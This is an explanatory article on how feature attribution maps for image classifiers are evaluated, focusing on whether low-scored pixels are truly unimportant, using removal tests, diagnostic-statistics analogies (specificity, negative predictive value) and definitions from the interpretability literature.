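# Specificity in feature attribution: are the pixels that an attribution map scores low really unimportant to the network?

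## Attribution maps and the removal of pixels

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. When the input is an image, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores form a second image, the attribution map, in which brighter pixels have higher scores. Researchers and engineers use these maps to debug networks and check them for unwanted bias. An attribution method's specificity is, roughly, how well it keeps scores low for pixels the network does not use.

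An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image, three numbers per pixel for a colour picture, and returns a score for each class it can recognise. The class with the highest score is the prediction. In a neural network, this function is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples until the right class tends to get the highest score. Many experiments in this field use ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. Its most common version has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

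Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, compare two maps of a handwritten 3. The map they consider useful highlights the horizontal bar in the middle of the digit and the empty space on its left, where an 8 or a 9 would have a stroke. They reject the other map, which highlights the whole digit, because those pixels alone do not distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. Empty space can therefore carry some of the evidence, and a viewer who expects only the inked pixels to be important will misread the map.

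### How the methods compute their scores

An attribution method produces such a map for a given network. Write $S(x)$ for the network's score for the class in question and $x_i$ for the value of pixel $i$. The simplest method is the input gradient, $\partial S/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when pixel $i$ changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) used it to produce maps for single images. A known weakness is that a pixel can have a small gradient even when removing it would change the score a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the one-input function $S(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. At $x = 1$ the function has nearly flattened out, so the gradient is only about 0.034, yet lowering $x$ to 0 reduces the score from 0.993 to 0.

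Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value, $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$. Where the blank background has the value 0, every background pixel then scores exactly 0, whatever the network does with it, and that includes the telling gap beside the 3. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, and fades it step by step into the real one. The score of a pixel is its total change in value times the average gradient along the way:

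$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, so the single input in the flattened example above receives the full 0.993. A pixel that equals the baseline still gets 0.

SmoothGrad (Smilkov et al., 2017) adds random noise to several copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the layers but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into 0. This makes the maps look cleaner. GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, where the network represents the image as a stack of coarse grids. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. Stretching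 the result to the size of the image gives a blurry map in which neighbouring pixels have similar scores.

SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A pixel's score is the change in the network's output when that pixel is added, averaged over all orders in which the pixels could be added. The exact calculation takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ inputs, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about twenty inputs, so people approximate the scores for images. They must also decide what the network receives in place of the pixels that have not yet been added.

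### Why looking at the map is not enough

Different attribution methods often give different maps of the same prediction, and there is no known correct map to check them against. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) remark in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew what was important to the network would not need to estimate it. Without such a check, people are tempted to trust the map that looks most sensible.

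Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested how far that kind of trust is justified. They computed maps for a picture of a junco, a small bird, using Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Then they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, block by block starting from the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that explains the trained network should change when the learned weights are removed. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed the same, as it did across all the architectures and datasets they tried.

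Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient fell in between. The shape of the bird remained visible after several blocks of weights were randomized, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The shape remains because both methods multiply by the input, so the image itself appears in the map. Sarpong and Commey list both as plain passes in their evidence summary, which is fair for the signed scores but too generous for what a viewer sees. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the maps.

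Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, challenge the conclusion about Guided Backpropagation. They agree that a map which does not depend on the network is useless for debugging it, but they dispute that the method must be at fault when the maps of a trained and a random network look the same. In MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture. A correct map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may well do so too, because even random layers can represent what is in the picture. ImageNet photographs, which tend to show one centred object, could produce a similar effect.

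To separate the two explanations, they built tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's map. For one task, they removed the bottom half of each digit in a randomly chosen half of the images and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. Guided Backpropagation's map of a whole digit differed clearly between the trained and the random network. For another task, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the picture from the espresso's group. For a ResNet18 fine-tuned to about 77% accuracy, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave positive scores only to the espresso. For the random network, and for the pretrained one before fine-tuning, the maps had positive scores on both pictures.

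Yona and Greenfeld compared these maps by eye, on tasks designed for the purpose, so their results do little to show that Guided Backpropagation is reliable for general use. Their objection to the inference still holds. It also leaves the randomisation checks rather weak, since a map can change completely with the weights and still give low scores to pixels that matter to the network.

### Removing pixels and watching the output

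The usual alternative to judging an attribution map by eye is to alter the image and measure how the network's output changes. If a pixel mattered, removing it should change the score. But the network has a fixed number of inputs, each of which must receive a number, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with one meant to carry no information. This replacement value can be black, the dataset mean, random noise or a blend of the neighbouring pixels. None of these is neutral in itself, so the choice can determine whether a pixel appears important. Black, for example, is a colour like any other, and blacking out the gap beside a 3 on a black background leaves the image unchanged.

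The map's scores determine the order in which pixels are removed. Most-important-first removal (MoRF) takes pixels in descending order of score, and a good map makes the output fall quickly. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), an early statement of the idea, counts a ranking as optimal if the output falls faster than under any other ranking. Least-important-first removal (LeRF) takes pixels in ascending order, and a good map leaves the output nearly unchanged until many pixels have been removed.

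Samek and colleagues set the early standard for MoRF. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by the map. Starting from the top, they filled one square after another with uniformly random values, because they wanted a region to count as highly relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. Their summary figure is the area over the resulting curve,

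$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. A steep early fall gives a large value. They ran 100 steps on 5,040 images from each of three datasets and repeated the process ten times to even out the noise. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that redistributes the class score backwards through the layers until it reaches the pixels, came first on all three. Gradient maps did worse than a random order on one of them, the scene collection SUN397.

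### Retraining

An image with many pixels removed is unlike the network's training images, and the network's score may fall for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 classifier that reached 76.68% accuracy on clean ImageNet images but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way still reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information. Their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore removes the top-scoring pixels from every training and test image and trains five new networks at each level of removal. It ranks maps by how much these removals lower the new networks' accuracy, with a larger drop counting as better. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random removal.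 SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, did far better.

Retraining provides this control, but the retrained networks are no longer the one that the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on baseline images for attribution, therefore concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues' own toy experiment shows that these can differ from the features a particular model uses. They generated data with 16 inputs, of which only 4 carried information about the label, and removed the 12 uninformative inputs first. A linear model without retraining quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until the removal reached the informative inputs. Hooker and colleagues treat the early loss without retraining as an artefact. But all 16 inputs also shared a common noise term, and a fitted linear model can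 use the uninformative inputs to subtract that noise from the informative ones. On this reading, the original model did depend on the uninformative inputs, and retraining hid that dependence.

Retraining also has smaller problems. Srinivas and Fleuret observe in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. Song, Cha and Seo find in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) that post-processing a map can often improve its ROAR result without adding any information about the network, and they trace this to a bias towards blurry masks.

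Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse procedure, Keep And Retrain, which keeps the top-scoring pixels and removes the low-scoring ones. The methods differed little on this test. That is perhaps unsurprising, since a random tenth of the pixels is enough for a new network to reach 63.53% accuracy. A new network can learn from almost any selection, including one that leaves out pixels the old network relied on.

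### The second claim

Readers of an attribution map infer that the bright pixels mattered to the output and that the dark ones did not. MoRF mainly tests the first inference. In Samek and colleagues' experiments, the 100 removal steps covered 15.7% of each image, and they write that the order among the non-relevant regions "is not important" for their measure.

Suppose an image has ten regions, three of which matter, and a map ranks two of those at the top and the third at the very bottom. Removing the top two produces a steep fall in the network's output, so the map does well. A test that stops early misses the error at the bottom of the ranking, whereas LeRF, which removes the lowest-ranked regions first, would expose it at the first step. Srinivas and Fleuret make the same distinction when they contrast a perturbation test that emphasises finding unimportant regions with ROAR, which favours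 maps that find the important ones. The claim that low-scored pixels are unimportant therefore needs its own test, even when a map does well on the high-scored ones.

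## Sensitivity and specificity of an attribution map

Diagnostic medicine has exact terms for these two inferences. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines sensitivity as the share of people with the disease whom the test marks positive, and specificity as the share of people without the disease whom it marks negative. Both ratios are conditioned on the patient's true state, which a patient with a negative result does not know. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that belong to people without the disease, measures how far that patient can trust the result.

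In an attribution map, pixels take the place of patients and a high score takes the place of a positive result. Suppose for now that every pixel is either important to the network's output or unimportant, although drawing that line is difficult in practice. Each pixel then falls into one of four cells, which *From blue November to broader diagnosis* lays out in the same way for medical tests:

| | Important pixel | Unimportant pixel |
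|---|---|---|
| High score | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Low score | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The counts in these cells give four ratios:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{negative predictive value} = \frac{TN}{TN+FN}$$

Precision is the share of high-scoring pixels that are important to the network. Sensitivity and specificity divide by a column total in the table, while precision and negative predictive value divide by a row total.

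The scores in a map vary continuously, so its sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold chosen to separate high scores from low ones. The threshold can be a value, such as every score above 0, or a rank, such as the top 20% of pixels. Lowering the threshold moves pixels from the bottom row of the table to the top row, so sensitivity rises or stays the same and specificity falls or stays the same.

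Many methods give a negative score to a pixel that counts against the class. In a signed ranking, such a pixel can end up at the bottom, below pixels that do nothing, even though the network uses it. Ranking by absolute value avoids this. Colour images raise a similar problem, because a method may return three scores per pixel. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) averages the three, so a pixel with the scores 1, −1 and 0 ends up at 0.

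### Two maps of one image

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 20 of them important. Map A gives high scores to 20 pixels, 15 of which are important. Map B gives high scores to 60 pixels, including all 20 important ones.

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 15 | 20 |
| False positives | 5 | 40 |
| False negatives | 5 | 0 |
| True negatives | 75 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 15/20 = 0.75 | 20/20 = 1.0 |
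| Specificity | 75/80 = 0.94 | 40/80 = 0.5 |
| Precision | 15/20 = 0.75 | 20/60 = 0.33 |
| Negative predictive value | 75/80 = 0.94 | 40/40 = 1.0 |

Map B is safer than Map A for discarding pixels, because all of its low-scoring pixels are unimportant, while 5 of Map A's 80 low-scoring pixels matter. But Map B also flags half of the unimportant pixels, so someone who uses it to find the evidence will look at two irrelevant pixels for every relevant one.

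Map A's negative predictive value also makes the map look better than it is. Since 80% of the pixels are unimportant, a map that flagged 20 pixels at random would reach 0.80 on average. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that predictive values vary with how common a disease is, and here they vary with how common important pixels are. Suppose another image has 160 pixels, 80 of them important, and a map of it has the same sensitivity and specificity as Map A. That map gives low scores to 20 important pixels and 75 unimportant ones, so its negative predictive value is only 75/95, or 0.79.

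### Two descriptions of specificity

In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) use LeRF to compare attribution methods and say that it reveals their specificity. At the start of their experiments, they say the test shows "how well the method avoids attributing high scores to unimportant features", and later that it shows "if the low scoring elements reported by attribution methods are really unimportant".

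Specificity, in the diagnostic sense, measures how well a map avoids giving high scores to unimportant features. *Saliency Cards*, a 2022 framework for documenting attribution methods, has a related criterion called minimality, which it defines as how many unnecessary features receive a significant value. Negative predictive value is the fraction of low-scoring features that are really unimportant. Map B has a perfect negative predictive value but a specificity of only 0.5. Conversely, a map that flags only one pixel, an important one, has a specificity of 1.0, even though 19 of its 99 low-scoring pixels matter.

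Under one condition, however, the two descriptions always favour the same map. Let $n$ be the number of pixels, $m$ the number of important ones and $q$ the number that the map flags. The flagged pixels are the true and false positives, so $q = TP + FP$. The important pixels are the true positives and the false negatives, so $m = TP + FN$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$FP - FN = q - m$$

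For Map A both sides are 0, and for Map B both are 40. If two maps of the same image flag equally many pixels, $m$ and $q$ are the same for both, and each extra false negative brings one extra false positive. The ratios can be written as

$$\text{specificity} = 1 - \frac{FP}{n-m} \qquad \text{negative predictive value} = 1 - \frac{FN}{n-q}$$

so the map with the higher specificity also has the higher negative predictive value. When $q = m$, the two ratios are equal, as they are for Map A.

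Removal tests usually meet this condition, because they take the same share of pixels from every image whichever map orders them. If these tests counted errors directly, the maps of any one image would rank the same at each step under both of Khakzar and colleagues' descriptions. Averages over many images can still disagree, because among images of the same size, a false positive lowers specificity more in an image with few unimportant pixels, while a false negative lowers negative predictive value by the same amount in every image at a fixed $q$.

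Specificity and negative predictive value can also be far apart. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels, to keep the altered images close to real ones. Removing the lowest 15 pixels from the 100-pixel image treats the other 85 as high-scoring, and at least 65 of those must be unimportant. Even a perfect ranking then has a specificity of only 15/80, or 0.19, while its negative predictive value is 1.0. Negative predictive value therefore makes more sense as a measure early in LeRF. A threshold on the score does not fix $q$, so two maps can then differ as Maps A and B do.

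### Other meanings of sensitivity

The word "sensitivity" has several other uses in this literature. Khakzar and colleagues call the plain gradient a measure of local sensitivity, meaning how strongly the output responds to a slight change in a pixel. They also use the word for how much a map changes in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation check. The gradient map is among the most sensitive in this second sense, but Khakzar and colleagues find that it does not highlight the important features.

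Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who proposed Integrated Gradients, used "sensitivity" for a pair of axioms, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020) summarise in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. The first axiom is that if an image and a baseline differ in one feature and the network's predictions for them differ, that feature should receive a non-zero score. The second is that a feature the network does not depend on should receive a score of zero. Leavitt and Morcos connect failures of these axioms with false negatives and false positives.

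Later authors sometimes define sensitivity by only one of the two requirements. A survey of medical applications, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), calls a method sensitive if it meets the non-zero requirement. A value barely above zero is enough to meet it, so a high score is not guaranteed. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) instead uses "sensitivity" for the zero requirement, which is a condition against false positives and therefore closer to specificity.

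Their condition covers very few pixels, though, because it applies only when changing the pixel would not affect the output for any possible input. A corner pixel that the network ignores in one photograph may matter in another, and the axiom then doesn't restrict its score in either. Taimeskhanov and Garreau say that naive attempts to state the condition for a single input lead to contradictions.

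Sensitivity-n concerns sums of scores. A map satisfies it if, for every set $T$ of exactly $n$ pixels,

$$\sum_{i \in T} a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus T})$$

where $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $x_{\setminus T}$ is the image with those pixels removed. Here $n$ is the size of the set, not of the image. *A Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2023) gives this exact form. Gevaert and colleagues describe a graded version, which removes random sets of $n$ pixels and computes the correlation between the summed scores and the change in output. It assesses the map as a whole, whereas MoRF and LeRF each assess one end of it. Max-Sensitivity, another metric they use, measures how robust a map is to small, insignificant changes in the image. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), sensitivity is the change in the prediction after removal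 of the top-scoring features, so it is a MoRF measurement.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) keeps the statistical meaning but applies it to a user's conclusions about models instead of to the pixels of one image. The user decides from the scores whether to reject a null hypothesis, for instance that the output does not respond to a certain feature. Specificity is the probability that the user does not reject the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models in question, so a method that works for most networks can still have a specificity of 0.

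*Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Jia, Saowakon and colleagues, 2023) uses "specificity" in a second sense, as the name of an axiom. It proves that no attribution algorithm can satisfy specificity, additivity, completeness and baseline invariance together.

### Soundness and completeness

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, divide the errors of a map much as the four-cell table does, but also take the size of the scores into account. They write $\eta(F) \geq 0$ for the score of a feature $F$, here a pixel, and $\varphi(F) \geq 0$ for the amount of predictive information that it holds for the network. The attributed set $A$ contains every pixel with $\eta(F) > 0$, and the predictive set $I$ contains every pixel with $\varphi(F) > 0$. The attributed set is sound if it lies entirely within $I$, and complete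 if it contains all of $I$. Two ratios measure how close a map comes:

$$\text{soundness} = \frac{\sum_{F \in A \cap I} \eta(F)}{\sum_{F \in A} \eta(F)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_{F \in A \cap I} \varphi(F)}{\sum_{F \in I} \varphi(F)}$$

Soundness is precision with each pixel weighted by its score, and completeness is sensitivity with each pixel weighted by its information. If all weights are equal and the unflagged pixels score 0, Map A gets 0.75 on both, while Map B has a soundness of 0.33 and a completeness of 1.0. If Map B instead scored its 20 important pixels at 10 each and the 40 unimportant ones at 1 each, its soundness would rise to 200/240, or 0.83, but its specificity with the threshold at zero would still be 0.5.

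Neither ratio counts true negatives, so neither is equivalent to specificity or negative predictive value. A completeness of 1 means that the map has no false negatives, so every pixel that scores zero is unimportant and the negative predictive value is also 1. With a completeness of 0.95, we know much less about the pixels that score zero, because the missing 5% of the information could be in one pixel or spread over thousands.

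Since nobody knows $\varphi$, Li and colleagues infer it from accuracy. They assume that, of two sets of pixels, the one that gives the network lower accuracy holds less predictive information. To compare the completeness of two methods, they remove every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold, fill the gaps by interpolation and record the fall in accuracy. The method with the larger fall is more complete. Like MoRF, this test removes high-scoring pixels, but it evaluates the low-scoring ones because only they remain. If the network still classifies the images well, the map has missed useful information. The test favours maps that give many pixels high scores, so Li and colleagues pair it with soundness.

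Li and colleagues measure soundness by adding pixels in descending order of score, one batch at a time, until the network reaches a chosen accuracy. A batch that raises accuracy by less than a small tolerance counts as non-predictive. Soundness is the share of the total score that belongs to the other batches. The proof behind this procedure has a gap, because it takes equal accuracy to mean equal information when its assumption covers only unequal accuracies. If one ear of a dog has already been added, adding the other may not change accuracy, even if the network uses both. The procedure would then count the second ear as a false positive. Li and colleagues recognise that a pixel's contribution can depend on which others are present. To reduce the resulting bias, they add whole batches and stop before accuracy levels off.

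They first checked both measures on synthetic data with 200 inputs and a linear model, where they knew the correct maps. Adding false scores to a map should lower its soundness, and deleting correct scores should lower its completeness. They report that the measures behaved as expected, although their sentence on the completeness results appears to swap the two kinds of altered map.

The next experiment altered maps from three attribution methods for VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, so that the scores changed a lot but the pixel order hardly changed. It then measured the smallest distance between the result curves of any two versions of a map. This distance averaged 0.503 for completeness and 0.183 for soundness, compared with 0.019 and 0.014 for two MoRF tests. This confirms that rank-based tests are insensitive to the size of the scores, but it does not show that the new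 measures are more accurate, since a cut-off based on values will move when the values change.

Li and colleagues' comparison of attribution methods is more relevant to low scores. Three ways of averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the image all clearly improved its soundness, but only one, SmoothGrad, improved its completeness. They call the gain in completeness from such averaging very marginal. A cleaner map may therefore have fewer false positives but still miss nearly as much of what the network uses. No method ranked first in both soundness and completeness. GradCAM was among the sounder methods, and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a smooth mask over the most influential regions, was among the more complete. Li and colleagues suggest Extremal Perturbation for uses such as clinical medicine, where missing a relevant feature has serious consequences.

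"Completeness" has more than one meaning. Bilodeau and colleagues, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau, use it for the summation property of Integrated Gradients, which does not rule out false negatives. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023), completeness depends on the average error in the scores of the pixels that influenced the output, so measuring it requires a known correct map.

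Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, borrow the terms "completeness" and "soundness" from logic, where a complete system can prove every true statement and a sound one cannot prove a false statement. They keep only the top-scoring pixels, grey out the rest and average the probability of a label over all possible numbers of kept pixels. A map is complete to the extent that this average stays as high as the label's probability for the full image. In one example, the network gave the label "desk" a probability of 0.67, and the average for their own map was 0.65, a completeness of 0.97. The average for an earlier method's map was 0.43, a completeness of 0.64. Soundness requires that the kept pixels do not make a wrong label look likely. For a picture of a bird from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they found a mask that raised the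 average for "frog" to about 0.71, although the label's probability for the full picture was at most 0.00001.

Their completeness test greys out low-scoring pixels and gives a map a better score when the output falls only a little, whereas Li and colleagues' test removes high-scoring pixels and gives a better score when the output falls a lot. Other researchers call these two measurements sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sarpong and Commey trace the terms to DeYoung and colleagues and define sufficiency as the drop in output when only the top features remain. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) averages the change in output while removing the lowest-scoring features step by step, which is the same measurement as LeRF.

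## What makes a pixel unimportant

Nobody can calculate the specificity of a map without first deciding which pixels are unimportant, and there are several ways to decide. As before, $f(x)$ is the network's output and $x_{\setminus T}$ is the image without the pixels in $T$. Pixel $i$ could count as unimportant if any one of the following holds:

- It has no effect alone. Removing it from the full image leaves the output unchanged: $f(x_{\setminus \{i\}}) = f(x)$.
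- It has no effect in any combination. Whatever set $T$ of other pixels is already missing, removing $i$ as well changes nothing: $f(x_{\setminus (T \cup \{i\})}) = f(x_{\setminus T})$.
- It is dispensable. There is some set $T$ containing $i$ whose removal leaves the output unchanged: $f(x_{\setminus T}) = f(x)$.
- It is uninformative. Across the dataset, its value is statistically independent of the label, so knowing the pixel on its own does not help to predict the label.

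A pixel with no effect in any combination also has no effect alone, since $T$ can be empty. A pixel with no effect alone is dispensable, since $T$ can be the pixel by itself. Neither implication holds in reverse. Whether a pixel is uninformative is a separate question, because that definition does not involve the network $f$. The answer is the same for every image and every network trained on the data.

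### Two inputs that can replace each other

The definitions give different answers even for a model with two inputs, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which is the logical OR when the inputs can only be 0 or 1. Suppose both are 1 and removal replaces an input with 0. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Neither input has an effect when removed alone, and each is dispensable as long as the other stays, but neither meets the definition that requires an input to have no effect in any combination.

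A map that gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0 passes LeRF, because LeRF removes $x_2$ first and the output does not change. The opposite map, with $x_1$ at 0 and $x_2$ at 1, also passes. Each pass shows that the low-scoring input is dispensable given the rest, but not that it is irrelevant, since removing both inputs does change the output.

The ratios for the first map also depend on the definition of "unimportant". If inputs with no effect alone are unimportant, the map has one true negative and one false positive, so its specificity is 0.5 and its negative predictive value is 1. If unimportant inputs must have no effect in any combination, $x_2$ becomes a false negative and the negative predictive value drops to 0. Specificity is then undefined because there are no unimportant inputs.

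In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) use the OR case to criticize tests that remove the highest-scoring features first. They argue that whichever of the two inputs is removed first looks useless, because the prediction does not change. They see the same weakness in retraining, because if the original model used only $x_1$ and a retrained one does equally well with $x_2$, then $x_1$ wrongly appears not to matter. They instead alter photographs so that an accurate network has to use a known region.

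Photographs contain many such substitutes, like the two ears of a dog, and they are one reason the ranking of methods can depend on the order in which pixels are removed.

### The pixels of a bicycle wheel

Srinivas and Fleuret give a more familiar example in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. A bicycle in a photograph is still recognisable when any single pixel is missing, but much harder to recognise without a wheel or the drive chain. They conclude that the importance of a part cannot be deduced from the importance of its pixels considered one at a time.

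Substitution explains some of this, since neighbouring pixels show much the same thing. Small effects can also add up. A real network's score hardly ever stays exactly the same after a removal, so applying these definitions requires some tolerance. Suppose a wheel covers 2,000 pixels and removing any one of them lowers the score by 0.0003, whatever else is missing. With a tolerance of 0.001 per pixel, every pixel of the wheel counts as having no effect in any combination, but removing the whole wheel lowers the score by 0.6.

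This cannot happen with exact equality. If each pixel in a group has no effect in any combination, they can all be removed one after another without changing the output. The OR case shows that the weaker definitions, no effect alone and dispensability, do not carry over to groups even when equality is exact. In practice, then, the tolerance has to apply to the group as a whole.

### Sets that guarantee the output

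Dispensability as defined above is also too easy to satisfy, because removals can cancel out. Take the exclusive OR (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0. Replacing both with 0 leaves the output at 0, so both inputs count as dispensable, even though changing either one alone flips the output.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a stricter notion that rules this out. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if dropping any feature would break the guarantee. They call a feature necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. Both inputs of the XOR are necessary. In the OR case,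 each input is sufficient by itself, so both are relevant and neither is necessary.

One of their examples is a function of four binary inputs at the point (0, 0, 1, 1), where the output is 0. The minimal sufficient sets are inputs 1 and 2, and inputs 2 and 4. Input 2 is therefore necessary and input 3 is irrelevant. Inputs 1 and 4 behave like the OR pair, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0, but changing both makes it 1.

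Even an input that is irrelevant in this sense can affect the output in combination with other inputs. If input 2 changes to 1, the output becomes 1, and if input 3 then changes to 0, the output returns to 0. Input 3 never helps to guarantee the original prediction, but it can still affect the output once that prediction has changed.

### An input that contains only noise

So far, the disagreements have been about how a model responds to removals. Suppressor variables bring in the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from a model with two inputs and a label $z$ that is either 1 or −1. The first input is the label plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. A model that subtracts one from the other recovers the label perfectly:

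$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

Suppose the noise is −3. An example with the label 1 then has $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = -3$, and the output is 1. An example with the label −1 has $x_1 = -4$ and the same $x_2$, and the output is −1. A classifier given only $x_2$ could predict the label no better than chance. But replacing $x_2$ with 0 in the first example changes the output from 1 to −2, which is the wrong class. Input×Gradient gives $x_1$ a score of −2 and $x_2$ a score of 3, so the input that contains only noise gets the higher score.

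A variable like $x_2$ is a suppressor: it is independent of the label but helps the model to remove noise from an input that is not. The effect doesn't require the two noises to be identical. In the more general version, they have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation $c$, and the weights of the best linear classifier have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

For $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, values from one of the paper's plots, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative input's. The suppressor also has some importance when measured by removal. By the paper's formulas, setting its weight to 0 raises the mean squared error by 0.25, compared with 1.02 for the informative input.

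A few methods do give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One of them, the linear activation pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the simple example the output is $z$, which has a covariance of 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$. This map would score poorly on LeRF, because $x_2$ would be removed first and the output would change immediately.

### Is a high score for a suppressor a mistake?

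The high score for $x_2$ is correct if importance means influence on the model's output, but it is a false positive if importance means a statistical relation to the label.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, set out both definitions and argue that a feature should count as important only if it is related to the label. Their concern is that people may misread the scores. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but a blood marker for it has a different baseline in each sex. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the baseline and diagnose the disease more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

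*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024; current version April 2026) extends the argument to model checking and scientific discovery. A hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute such as sex to remove its influence from other inputs, so a high score doesn't show that the model treats the attribute as evidence about job performance. Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to use a feature. In one example, $x_1 = y - x_2$ and the model adds the two inputs, so its output is always $y$ and is statistically independent of $x_2$. They say that intervening on $x_2$ would not affect the output either.

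That is true of an intervention in the world, where a change in $x_2$ brings an opposite change in $x_1$. But removing $x_2$ by replacing it with 0 in the data leaves $x_1$ as it is. With $y = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, $x_1$ is −1, and the removal lowers the output from 1 to −1. The model function depends on $x_2$ even though its outputs on natural data do not vary with it. Much of the dispute is about which of these two facts an attribution map should show.

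The usual argument for defining importance by the model's behavior is that an explanation of a model should describe that model. Sarpong and Commey likewise define faithfulness as whether an attribution describes what the model actually does. The 2019 paper *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* supports the same view with a causal argument that one should attribute an output to its inputs by setting the inputs to chosen values, instead of conditioning on values observed together.

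*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of Shapley values and argues that the choice between them depends on the purpose. The interventional kind fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, so a feature that the model ignores always scores 0. The observational kind infers missing features from the known ones, so an ignored feature can receive credit if it correlates with one the model uses. For a linear model that predicted five-year mortality without access to body mass index, body mass index had an interventional score of 0 but a nonzero observational score.

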